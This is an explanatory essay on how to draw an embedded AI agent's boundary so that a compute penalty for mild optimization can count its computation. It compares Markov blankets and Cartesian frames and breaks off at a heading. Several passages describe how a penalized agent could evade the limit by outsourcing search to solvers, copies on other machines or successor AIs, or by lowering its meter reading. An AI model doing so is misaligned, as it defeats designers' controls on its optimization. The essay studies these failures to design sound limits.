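# Drawing the boundary of an embedded agent to count its computation

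## Why a limit on an agent's computation needs a boundary

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its thinking is a physical process that runs on a chip, draws power and takes time. Some researchers in the theory of artificial intelligence have suggested penalizing an agent's compute (the amount of computation it performs, in steps or operations) to keep a capable system from pursuing its goal to extremes. Applying such a penalty requires counting the agent's computation, which in turn requires a boundary between what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. The boundary looks obvious for a program running alone on one machine, but much less so for a program that calls other programs, starts copies of itself on other machines, and got its abilities from a training process that ended before it first ran.

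### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

The question doesn't arise in the standard models of rational action, because in them the agent is outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game.

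The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each program q of length ℓ(q) the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. The formula adds up only rewards. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the ideal policy (a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations) takes no account of the agent's own computation. No computer could run AIXI, and Demski and Garrabrant describe it as a more powerful sort of stuff than the environments it deals with.

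Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's second character, lives inside the environment she is trying to optimize. Embedded agents like her have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Most of these properties make Emmy's computation hard to count. Without well-defined channels, it is unclear where her thinking stops and outside events begin. Her material doesn't set her apart either, since a chip that runs her looks like a chip that runs something else. And because the world is larger than Emmy, it has room for other copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and note that Emmy might think she controls both or only one, depending on where she draws the line around herself. They raise this as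 a puzzle about decisions, but the same line also determines how much she computes, because if Emmy is both robots, she does twice as much computation.

### Mild optimization and the compute penalty

One reason to count an agent's computation is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the very best way to achieve it. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a survey of open problems in AI alignment, describe a system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips that then uses all its resources to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the same field, uses the example of a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. An agent that gets a utility of 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise has no reason to stop, because it ranks a 0.9999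 chance of a pink car above a 0.999 chance, and using more resources can nearly always raise the chance slightly.

One possible remedy is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan whose expected result meets a threshold. Taylor and colleagues object that the first such plan may be an extreme one, because "make as many paperclips as possible" is an excellent way to be 99.9% sure of having enough. Arbital objects that a satisficing agent may also accept a plan to replace itself with a maximizer, since that meets the threshold too.

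A compute penalty takes another route. It is a term in the agent's objective that subtracts a price for each unit of compute attributed to the agent. Megan Kinniment, in the essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, writes the objective as

U(s, C) = U_t(s) − U_C(C),

where s is the plan the agent adopts, U_t(s) is what the plan is worth for the task, C is the compute the agent spent searching for it, and U_C(C) is the charge. The proposal makes sense only for embedded agents. Because their search is an event in the world, an objective about the world can refer to it. The agent is still a maximizer, which Kinniment counts as a possible advantage over satisficing: there is no separate mild style of reasoning for the agent to discard when it gets the chance.

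*Cognitive Friction* (2026) traces the idea that thinking should be worth its cost from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who argued that an agent should compute only until the cost of computing outweighs the expected improvement in its decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations involved. The agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has positive value.

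*Learning When to Think* (2026) puts the rule into a form that shows what a higher price does. Let W_d be the value of acting after d steps of thought, c the price of a step, and F_d the best the agent can still obtain from step d onward, ignoring what it has already paid. At the last permitted step F_d equals W_d, and before that

F_d = max{W_d, F_{d+1} − c}.

Stopping is optimal exactly when W_d ≥ F_{d+1} − c. Raising c lowers the right-hand side and doesn't change W_d, so the condition first holds at the same step or an earlier one. The condition compares stopping with the whole remaining course of thought, because a first step may be worthless on its own but still worth taking if it leads to a useful second step.

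None of this guarantees a harmless result, because a short search can still land on an extreme plan. Taylor and colleagues raise the same objection to satisficing. Kinniment also expects that a workable penalty would count the computation used to carry out a plan as well as to choose it, since the two are hard to separate in practice. The agent would then favor plans that take little computation to carry out, so a designer could not adjust how mild the agent is without also changing which plans it prefers. In some settings the agent's best course might be to finish the easy part of a task and switch itself off.

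### The ticket example

Kinniment uses a slot machine to work out the effect of a price. Each ticket costs c and carries a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A player may buy any number of tickets before cashing in the highest one. Buying a ticket represents working out what one more plan is worth.

Suppose the best ticket so far shows b. The next one beats it with probability 1 − b, and a ticket that does beat it lies on average halfway between b and 1, which adds (1 − b)/2. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − b)²/2. Buying is worthwhile while that exceeds c, and the two are equal at

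b* = 1 − √(2c).

A player in this game only needs to look one ticket ahead. The gain from buying another ticket never increases, because the player's best ticket never gets worse, so a player who has no reason to buy now will have none later. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's notes on optimal stopping, derives the same value for a seller who pays c for each offer on an asset. Ferguson also proves that the rule is the same whether or not the seller may go back to earlier offers.

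With c = 0.02, the stopping value is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. One ticket in five is worth at least that much, so the player buys five on average. The last ticket is worth 0.9 on average and the five tickets cost 0.1, so the player nets 0.8. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player should not buy any.

Now suppose that three quarters of the computation behind each ticket happens somewhere the penalty does not count. The penalty falls to 0.005 per ticket, so the agent stops only at a ticket of at least 0.9 and goes through ten tickets on average. Its final ticket averages 0.95, the penalty takes 0.05, and its score rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If the penalty counted all the computation, it would take 0.2 and the score would be only 0.75. The agent has searched twice as long and done better by its own objective, but worse by the one its designer had in mind. If none of the computation is counted, the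 stopping value is 1, which no ticket will ever reach, so the agent never stops.

*Selecting Computations* (2014) contains a general result of this kind. When each computation costs c, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information (the gain from knowing everything relevant for free) divided by c. In the ticket game that gain cannot exceed 1, so the expected number of tickets is at most 50 at a price of 0.02 and 200 at 0.005. At a price of zero there is no ceiling, so the mildness comes entirely from the price the agent actually pays.

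In the appendix where Kinniment derives the stopping rule, the agent has a perfectly specified measure of its own thinking and incurs the same fixed penalty for every draw. The derivation relies heavily on this assumption, which amounts to supposing that somebody has already drawn the agent's boundary in the right place.

### One system, four totals

A hypothetical system shows how much an agent's computation count depends on where its boundary is drawn. An AI model runs as a process on one machine and uses 10 units of compute on its task. It calls a solver, a separate program that searches for answers, which uses 1,000 units. It also starts a copy of itself on another machine, which uses 500 units. The training run that produced the model used 1,000,000 units some months earlier.

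| What the line encloses | Compute counted |
|---|---|
| The model process | 10 |
| The model process and the solver | 1,010 |
| The model process, the solver and the copy | 1,510 |
| All of these and the training run | 1,001,510 |

The physical events are the same in every row, but the largest total is about a hundred thousand times the smallest. Other boundaries are possible. One that includes the copy but not the solver gives a total of 510.

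There is a case for each row. The model process is what the designer launched. The solver does most of the searching, which the penalty is meant to discourage. The copy runs the same program as the model, so leaving it out makes the count depend on which machine does a calculation. Kinniment lists how to treat training among the open questions. It may not matter much for a penalty per unit, because the agent cannot undo the training run, and in the stopping rule above, compute already used drops out of the decision. Adding a million units to the count changes the agent's total score but none of its later choices. Training matters a great deal for a cap. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes both a penalty on each computation and a fixed budget that allows only computations that still fit. If training counted toward a budget of 2,000 units, the agent would have exceeded it before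 its first step.

The solver and the copy run again for every plan the agent examines, so the penalty on computation matters for them too. Suppose each ticket takes one run of the model, the solver and the copy, and a designer sets the penalty at 0.02 for those 1,510 units. If all three are inside the boundary, the agent stops at 0.8 after about 5 tickets, having used about 7,550 units. If only the model process is inside, the agent's penalty per ticket is about 0.00013, and it stops at roughly 0.984 after about 61 tickets and 93,000 units.

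The literature on agents that are penalized for thinking is little help in drawing the boundary, because its models start from a list of computations that the modeler has written down. *Learning to select computations* also assumes that computations have no external effects, which is reasonable for an agent that weighs options internally but not for one that thinks by starting processes on other machines. *From Grind to Grasp* counts reading observations, choosing computations, using or storing their results and updating beliefs as the agent's work, but a solver or a copy of the agent could do any of these. *Cognitive Friction* covers agents that call outside tools, but its penalties for a call come from network congestion and delay, so a fast solver on an idle network would incur only a small penalty, however many operations it performed.

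### Four tests for a boundary

A boundary used for a compute penalty should be unique and measurable, it should cover work done for the agent elsewhere, and the agent should not be able to shrink it.

The boundary should be unique because the effect of a penalty per unit of computation depends on how much computation is counted. The designer in the last example chose a rate to suit a total of 1,510, and the same rate applied to a total of 10 produced twelve times as much searching. If a method for finding the boundary allows several answers, two engineers could apply it correctly to one system and report 10 and 1,510. Somebody would then have to choose between them on other grounds, and those grounds, more than the method, would determine the strength of the penalty.

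A limit on an agent's computation should cover work done elsewhere, because a hard search is just as extreme wherever it runs. Arbital gives the example of an agent that builds a second, hard-optimizing AI because doing so takes little effort. The outcome is as extreme as if the first agent had done the search itself. Arbital would also count optimizing processes that an agent starts as a side effect. But the count needs an outer boundary. Kinniment notes how hard it is to hold an agent responsible for the thinking of its delegates and successors without also counting all the human thinking that comes after it. If an engineer reads the agent's answer and puzzles over it for a week, the agent caused that thinking, but few people would count it as the agent's computation.

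A boundary can pass this second test at one moment and fail the third at the next. For example, a boundary might define the agent as everything on its own machine. This covers the solver and the copy while they run there. When the agent starts its next copy on a different machine, the count falls, although the boundary rule hasn't changed and no less computing takes place. An agent that maximizes the penalized objective has a reason to do this, since avoiding three quarters of the penalty in the ticket game raised its score from 0.80 to 0.90. The simplest way is to have a tool, a copy or another party compute on the agent's behalf. Taylor and colleagues raise the same concern about systems that outsource computation to the physical world, and say that mild optimization would be far simpler without this problem.

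Compute was attractive as something to limit because it can be measured. Taylor and colleagues observe that nobody yet knows how to penalize "optimizing too hard", because nobody knows how to measure optimization, whereas steps of computation can be counted. Kinniment points to a working case in Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time, a method for recurrent neural networks, which process their input in repeated steps. The network's own output sets the probability of taking another step, and the training objective penalizes the time taken. Counting is easy there because the designer built the loop. The worked system needs a meter to measure and report the agent's compute, and a meter on the model's machine would miss a solver running on a rented server. An agent with access to the meter might also lower the reading without computing any less. The second and fourth tests are in tension, since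 every extension of the boundary adds machines, owners or past events that the meter has to reach. The boundary that is easiest to measure is the one around the single process, which gives a count of 10.

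## Markov blankets: a boundary drawn from statistical independence

Distant events can affect what an agent thinks, but only through what reaches its senses. Someone who knew everything that had crossed the agent's surface would therefore learn nothing more about its inside by studying the rest of the world. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in this way, so looking for one is a way to find an agent's boundary without asking its designer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s as an aid to calculating with probabilities. Around 2012 the neuroscientist Karl Friston began to use it for the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and researchers have argued since about whether Pearl's mathematics supports this use.

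### Conditional independence and the blanket of a variable

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z),

where p(x | z) is the probability of x given z. Anybody who already knows Z then learns nothing about X from Y.

A camera watches a door, and a program reads the camera's reports, which are right nine times out of ten. The program starts planning with probability 0.8 if the report reads "open" and 0.1 if it reads "closed". If we know only that the door is open, the probability of planning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If we know only that it is closed, the probability is 0.17, so the probability depends on the door. But the report screens the program off from the door, because once we know the report, the probability is 0.8 for "open" and 0.1 for "closed" whether the door is open or not.

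Larger systems are easier to handle as a Bayesian network, a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. The arrows never form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one factor per variable:

p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ p(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ).

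The blanket of a variable x follows from this formula. To work out the probability of x given everything else, only the factors that mention x matter, because the others are the same for every value of x and cancel. The factors that matter are x's own, which also contains its parents, and those of x's children, which also contain the children's other parents. So the blanket of x consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The same rule gives the blanket of a group of variables, leaving out members of the group. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, apply the rule to a network of 20 variables in which one variable has two parents and two children, and the children have two other parents between them. Given those six variables, it is independent of the remaining 13.

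### Fifteen blankets in one system

The worked system forms a small network. The world affects a sensor, whose reading goes to the model process. The model also depends on the training run, which depends on the training data. The model sends a question to the solver and starts the copy. The model, the solver and the copy all feed into an action, which changes the world. In practice the solver's answer returns to the model. A diagram without loops can show that only by splitting the model into an earlier and a later step, so this simplified version combines the answers in the action instead.

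Under Pearl's rule, the model process's blanket consists of the sensor, the training run, the solver, the copy and the action. If we move the solver inside the boundary with the model, the other four variables still separate the pair from everything else.

The training run shows why the rule includes a child's other parents. Its blanket contains the training data, the model process and the sensor, although the sensor and the training run don't affect each other. If the model does something odd, learning that the sensor reading was normal gives us more reason to suspect the training. The reading therefore carries information about the training once we know what the model did.

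| Inside the boundary | Markov blanket | Compute inside |
|---|---|---|
| Model process | Sensor, training run, solver, copy, action | 10 |
| Model process and copy | Sensor, training run, solver, action | 510 |
| Model process and solver | Sensor, training run, copy, action | 1,010 |
| Model process, solver and copy | Sensor, training run, action | 1,510 |
| All of these and the training run | Sensor, training data, action | 1,001,510 |

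Every row satisfies the definition, and so does any other selection from the four processes, including odd ones such as the solver alone. There are 15 possible selections and no two add up to the same amount, so the definition allows 15 different totals for one system. Choosing the shortest blanket wouldn't help. It belongs to the solver and the copy taken together, which only the model and the action separate from the rest. That choice would give a total of 1,500 units and leave out the process that the designer launched.

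### Friston's four kinds of state

Friston uses Markov blankets in his free energy principle, a mathematical account of things that stay distinct from their surroundings. According to the principle, any such thing behaves as if it were inferring the causes of whatever affects it. The Markov blanket provides the account's definition of a "thing". *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) describes this definition as a stipulation that a thing has internal states that are independent of external states given the states of its blanket.

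Friston then divides the blanket into sensory states, which respond to external states but not internal ones, and active states, which respond to internal states but not external ones. The worked system fits this scheme well enough if the model, the solver and the copy are internal. The sensor reading is a sensory state and the action is an active state. The training run would also have to count as sensory, since it affects the internal states but they don't affect it.

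In a 2013 paper, *Life as We Know It*, Friston tried to show that such boundaries can form by themselves. Bruineberg and colleagues describe his procedure. Friston simulated a soup of particles in a viscous fluid, with short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces, and prevented a third of the particles from exerting any electrochemical force on the others. When the soup seemed to have settled, he recorded in a matrix which particles were affecting which others electrochemically. He then used spectral graph theory, a set of methods for finding tightly connected groups in such a matrix, to pick out the eight most densely coupled particles, which he called internal. He used Pearl's rule to find their blanket and sorted it into sensory and active particles. Plotted in space, the blanket forms a shell around the eight internal particles, rather like a cell membrane.

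Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the modeler decided much of this. Friston built the matrix from the electrochemical forces and left out the Newtonian ones without saying why. He also assumed that the soup had reached its final state when the simulation stopped, and he assumed in advance how many clusters of particles would make up the inside. The membrane-like shape isn't surprising, since particles that interact only at short range will have blankets made of their neighbors. Computer programs don't have to be close together to interact. A solver on another continent can be as tightly coupled to the model as one on the same chip, so a blanket around the worked system need not look like a surface.

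The count also depends on whether the agent includes its blanket. Friston and colleagues use "particle" for the internal states together with their blanket. If an agent is a particle in this sense, the model process on its own has a total of 1,001,510 units, though only 10 are inside the blanket, because the blanket contains the solver, the copy and the training run.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

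Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle use "Markov blanket" for two ideas. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a diagram that a scientist has drawn to calculate something. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world, which an organism has whether or not anybody draws it. Bruineberg and colleagues consider Pearl blankets extremely valuable tools, but they object that a Friston blanket needs extra assumptions about what exists, and that writers often present it as though it followed from Pearl's mathematics.

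One of their arguments bears directly on counting. In their network of 20 variables, choosing a different node as internal produces a different blanket, and nothing in the network favors either choice. The blanket is well defined only after someone has chosen the internal node, so it can't serve its intended purpose of determining what is internal. The 15 selections above have the same problem, and there the choice also changes the count.

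A second argument concerns co-parents and uses the knee-jerk reflex as its example. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick respond both to a tap from a doctor's hammer and to commands from the patient's brain. If the brain's command is the internal state and the spinal neurons are active states, the hammer is another parent of an active state, so it falls within the patient's blanket. Treating the spinal neurons as internal and the kick as the active state doesn't help, because somebody else could push the leg, and that push would then be the co-parent. The same problem arises with rented software. If the solver also takes questions from strangers, their programs are other parents of the solver's state, so they belong to the model's blanket even though they have nothing to do with its task.

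The modeler also chooses the diagram. An arrow can run straight from the hammer to the spinal neurons, or the tendon and the muscle can be placed between them, and this choice changes what counts as the patient's outermost sensory state. Modelers usually prefer the diagram that accounts for the data most simply, so the boundary depends on what data they have. For example, a brain scanner that records activity in small blocks of tissue cannot reveal a blanket around one neuron. Some people who use Markov blankets, including the philosopher Andy Clark, accept that there may be several at once. Clark applies them to the question of whether a mind can extend into its tools.

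Maxwell Ramstead, who works with Friston, replied in *The empire strikes back* (2021). He denies that there are two kinds of blanket, arguing that both are Markov blankets, one in static statistical inference and the other in systems that change over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same object among the natural numbers and the real numbers although its properties differ. No natural number lies between 1 and 2, but infinitely many real numbers do. He also rejects the charge of confusing a model with reality, because he takes the free energy principle to be a part of physics whose models are useful fictions. On this view, its boundaries are scientific models of boundaries, which researchers can test against data and improve.

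Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) develop the second point in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They compare the principle to a map of the parts of the world that themselves act like maps. The scientist has a model of the organism, and the organism has something like a model of its surroundings, but Ramstead et al. see no confusion between these two levels of modeling.

This may be an adequate defense of the free energy principle, but it gives little help in counting an agent's compute. Ramstead's comparison with numbers answers the complaint that Friston's mathematics departs from Pearl's, but leaves open which variables belong inside the boundary. In his second reply, he concedes that the boundary is part of the modeler's description. Testing such descriptions against data would rule some out, but it would favor the one that predicts best, and a designer who wants to limit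 search needs a boundary that includes the search. A model that treats the solver as a separate object might predict the system's behavior very well and still leave 1,000 units of compute out of the count.

### Two definitions that do not agree

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) makes a separate criticism of the mathematics in Friston's own framework. It points out that papers by Friston and his collaborators define the blanket in different ways. One definition requires that internal and external states affect each other only through the blanket. The other requires that they be independent given the blanket's present state, under the steady-state distribution, which is the long-run distribution into which the system settles. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

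A small example shows how they come apart. Let an external quantity e drive a blanket quantity b, which drives an internal quantity m:

de/dt = −e + noise
db/dt = e − b + noise
dm/dt = b − m + noise

The three noises are independent and equally strong, scaled so that e has variance 1. Plainly e affects m only through b, which satisfies the first definition. In the steady state the variance of b is 3/2, and the covariances are 1/2 for e and b, 7/8 for b and m, and 1/4 for e and m. For variables of this kind (jointly Gaussian ones), e and m are independent given b only if

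cov(e, m) = cov(e, b) · cov(b, m) / var(b).

The left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 0.29, so the second definition fails. It fails because the present value of m depends on b's value a moment ago as well as its value now, and e carries some information about b's recent past.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that the free energy lemma, the central lemma of the original theory, is false as stated. They add that these problems do not rule out the general idea or affect models that assume an agent from the start.

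In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept some of the observations but deny that any of them defeats the principle. They say it applies only to systems that meet both conditions, and acknowledge in a footnote that early papers didn't make this explicit. They then work out which patterns of influence allow both conditions to hold. One special case is a simple chain, in which the outside affects sensory states, sensory and active states affect each other, and active states and the inside affect each other. Biehl and colleagues question whether "sensory" still makes sense as a name when sensory states cannot affect the inside directly. Friston and colleagues treat this arrangement as one possibility among several, and compare it to a cell whose membrane lies over a layer of active filaments.

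Later work has loosened the definition in two ways. One is to weaken it to a "soft" sense that allows some leakage. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on another critique of blankets, reports that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets in this sense. This keeps the principle general, but if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does little to single out an agent. The other way is to condition on the blanket's whole history. In the example above, only b and m's own noise drive m, so once every past value of b is known, e adds no information about m.

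In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Beck and Ramstead adopt this version and acknowledge that systems with the right pattern of influences do not in general have a blanket in their steady state. The difference matters in practice for software. A snapshot of the traffic between a model and its surroundings would not screen off a model that remembers earlier messages, so an auditor would need a complete log.

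### An agent that moves

So far the inside has been a fixed list of variables. Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no such list can follow an agent whose movements depend on what happens to it. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which summarizes Demski's doubts as an imagined conversation, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper. Each variable describes a small region of space at one time, and the grasshopper may hop either of two ways depending on what it senses. A fixed set of regions that covers both possible hops will include some empty air. A set limited to regions certain to contain the grasshopper can't include any regions after the hop.

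Conway's Game of Life allows an exact version. Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A live cell with two or three live neighbors among the eight around it stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The cells themselves stay in place, so the glider is made of different cells as it moves.

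Each cell at each step can be treated as a variable. Its blanket consists of the nine cells that determine it at the step before, the nine it helps determine at the step after, and the 24 nearby cells that also help determine those later nine, 42 in all. The three-by-three box around an undisturbed glider has a blanket too, a ring two cells wide that contains 40 cells at each step. The glider's path is predictable, so an observer could list in advance every cell and step that belongs to the box or the ring.

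Now suppose that a reflector, a stable pattern that turns gliders through a right angle, may or may not be in the glider's path, and that nobody knows beforehand. After that point the glider will be on one of two tracks. A fixed list can include the boxes on both tracks, in which case half of them never contain the glider, or it can leave out both and lose the glider at the fork. Waiting to see which track the glider takes doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by probabilities before the values are known. Once an observer knows every cell, no cell carries further information about any other, so any set would count as a blanket. The modeler could instead draw a network with one node for the glider at each moment, wherever it is, but that requires already having located the glider by some other means.

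The copy in the worked system has the same problem. Suppose it may start on any of 50 rented machines, depending on that day's prices, and each machine also does 2,000 units of work for other customers. A fixed boundary drawn beforehand must either leave out all the machines and miss the copy's 500 units, or include them all and count 100,000 units of other customers' computing as the agent's.

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the argument defines a blanket too narrowly, as a particular set of nodes that cuts through a given network. The general definition requires only some random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, and that variable may be a complicated function of the nodes. For example, "the contents of the ring around the glider, wherever the glider is" is a valid random variable, although it refers to different cells in different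 histories. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. He also withdrew his endorsement of the argument. The grasshopper dialogue's author then removed it from a longer piece, also noting that three other alignment researchers had disagreed with the criticism.

After the retraction, Wentworth still thought that something about the agent's location was missing, since anyone who knows which function of the variables is the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, answering that a person might know that the temperature and lighting at the surface of somebody's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He saw a different problem, which was that a blanket that no longer comes from a causal network may also lose the distinction between what enters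 an agent and what leaves it.

Andrew Critch's directed Markov blankets keep that distinction by splitting the boundary into a part through which influence enters and a part through which it leaves. The boundary's location can depend on the state of the world. Critch's definition also allows a little information to leak past the boundary, whereas Pearl's allows none.

Wentworth's reply shows that a blanket can follow a moving agent, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. To compute the contents of the ring, a program must first scan the grid for the glider, using a rule for recognizing gliders that the programmer wrote.

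### Detecting blankets that change

Beck and Ramstead tried to automate the search for blankets, partly to answer a standing objection that blankets cannot describe a flame, whose matter changes from moment to moment. They trace the objection to the assumption that a blanket must stay attached to the same elements. They argue that this assumption is too strict, since it excludes flames and most living things, and also too lax, since it admits any stretch of an unburned fuse as an object. But dropping it adds many more candidates. Even with fixed blankets, the number of candidates grows combinatorially with the number of elements, and the search is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Beck and Ramstead conclude that choosing among the blankets requires a further principle, and they use simplicity. The best labels are those that give the whole system the simplest description.

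Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels every element at every moment as environment, boundary or inside. An element's label can change, but it cannot go from inside to environment without first being boundary. A few summary variables describe each region, and the region's elements depend only on those. The summary variables for the inside and the environment interact only through the boundary's. The algorithm adjusts the labels and the summary variables in turn until they fit the data. Because different starting points can lead to different answers, Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times for each system and reported the run with the best score, which increases with goodness of fit and decreases with complexity.

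They tested it on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes momentum from one end to the other. An older method with fixed blankets found a single object centered on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm found two main solutions. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are moving, on either side, and the boundary exists only for the instant of a collision. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary, the ball swinging on one side is the object, and the ball swinging on the other side is the environment. People see the toy in both ways. The two solutions can give different values for the object's energy at the same moment.

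In the more demanding test, a burning fuse, Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, each recorded at 200 places and 800 points in time. The algorithm usually labeled the flame as the object, with a boundary in front of it and another behind, and the object's label disappeared when the flame went out. In some lower-scoring runs, it labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead. A third simulation modeled particles that gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching between the two labels.

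These results answer the objection about flames, at least in simulation, but the method is not yet suited to penalizing an agent for its compute. Beck and Ramstead write that the algorithm sorts systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction", partly because it assumes linear dynamics and partly because, without fresh observations, its labels drift toward an even spread over the possibilities. A compute penalty depends on prediction because an agent deciding whether to start another copy has to know whether the copy's work will count, and the algorithm can label the copy only after observing it. Beck and Ramstead also say that their labels have no special metaphysical standing and are good insofar as they help to predict and compress data.

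### The four tests applied to blankets

Markov blankets determine a unique boundary only with a further criterion for choosing among them. Simplicity might be that criterion, and it is more principled than a designer's preference. But the result then depends on which simple models the method considers, how it scores them and what data it has, so two engineers with different logs could still report different amounts of computation for the same agent.

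Markov blankets handle computation done elsewhere fairly well, because the definition doesn't require the inside to be in one place. Beck and Ramstead explicitly allow a boundary in disconnected pieces. A single blanket can therefore enclose the model, a solver on a rented server and a copy in another country, but it can equally well leave out any of them.

The agent can influence the result because it decides which processes exchange data. Suppose the copy stops sending its answers back to be combined, and instead reads its own data and acts through its own account. Only the instruction that started it would then connect it to the model. A method that looks for the simplest description would probably treat the copy as a separate object, and the count would fall from 1,510 to 1,010. Beck and Ramstead tested the method on toys, flames and particles, which don't act to change how they are labelled,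 so their results don't show how it would perform against an agent that does.

Measurement is the hardest test for Markov blankets, even for an auditor with unlimited data. Estimating whether variables are independent requires many runs in which they vary, and software often doesn't vary in the right way. If the solver always returns the same answer to the same question, the question determines the answer, so an auditor who knows the question learns nothing more from the answer. The statistics therefore don't reflect the 1,000 units that the solver used to find it.

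Even a perfectly drawn blanket would not measure the computation inside it. Beck and Ramstead define two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever happens inside. A solver that examines thousands of plans before it answers would therefore be the same type as a table that lists the same answers in advance. The compute penalty is supposed to be large for the solver and almost zero for the table. To apply it, a designer would still have to count the steps of every process inside the blanket.

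## Cartesian frames: a boundary between choices and circumstances

Markov blankets come from data about which variables carry information about which others, whereas a Cartesian frame starts from a list of choices. Its boundary separates everything an agent could decide from the circumstances it might face. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, developed the idea in a series of posts that opened with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) later presented part of it to philosophers.

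### Options, states and worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of states its environment can be in, and the dot is a function that gives a world a · e for every option a and state e. If A and E are finite, the frame is a table with one row per option and one column per state.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The worlds in this frame are numbers that represent how much she likes each outcome.

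| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the seaside road, cloud hides the view and rain also makes her late. The highway is fast in any weather.

Like an ordinary decision matrix, the table shows the driver's options and where they would lead, but it contains no probabilities and no prediction of what she will do. Garrabrant wanted to replace the usual model of an agent, in which inputs arrive and outputs leave through fixed channels, with one that derives inputs and outputs from the table. In place of outputs he uses control. An agent can ensure a property of the world if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can prevent it if some row contains no such worlds. An agent controls the property if it can do both.

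The driver can ensure an outcome worth exactly 5 by taking the highway. She can't prevent it, because the seaside road is also worth 5 under cloud. Suppose she discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather. Taking it would prevent a 5, so she now controls whether she gets one.

### Equivalent frames

If a second highway were also worth 5 in every column, it would add a row to the table without giving the driver a real choice. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore merge rows that have the same entries, and do the same with columns. Two frames are equivalent (formally, biextensionally equivalent) if they are the same after this merging, apart from the names of their rows and columns.

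Which columns merge depends on how much detail the worlds contain. In another of the paper's examples, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. The fruit on offer is either oranges or apples, and chocolate may or may not be available, so the table has four columns. If the worlds record which snack the agent gets, all four columns differ. If they record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, and it likes oranges and apples equally, the two columns without chocolate become identical and so do the two with it, which leaves two distinct columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call the less detailed set of worlds a coarse version of the other.

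### Two kinds of subagent

An agent can be part of another in two ways. One is as an additive subagent, which faces the same environment with fewer options. For example, the driver who has promised herself not to take the country road is an additive subagent of the driver without that promise.

A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Suppose one player chooses x, a teammate chooses y, z covers everything else, and f(x, y, z) is the resulting world. The team's options are the pairs (x, y), and its environment's states are the values of z. For the player alone, the options are the values of x, and the states are the pairs (y, z), because the teammate's decision is now one of the circumstances. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in the series, Garrabrant describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative ones as having less refined options.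 The player's options are less refined than the team's because choosing x narrows down the pair (x, y) without settling it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that any subagent can be built from these two kinds, by first removing some of the larger agent's options and then taking one member of the agent that remains.

### Moving the solver across the line

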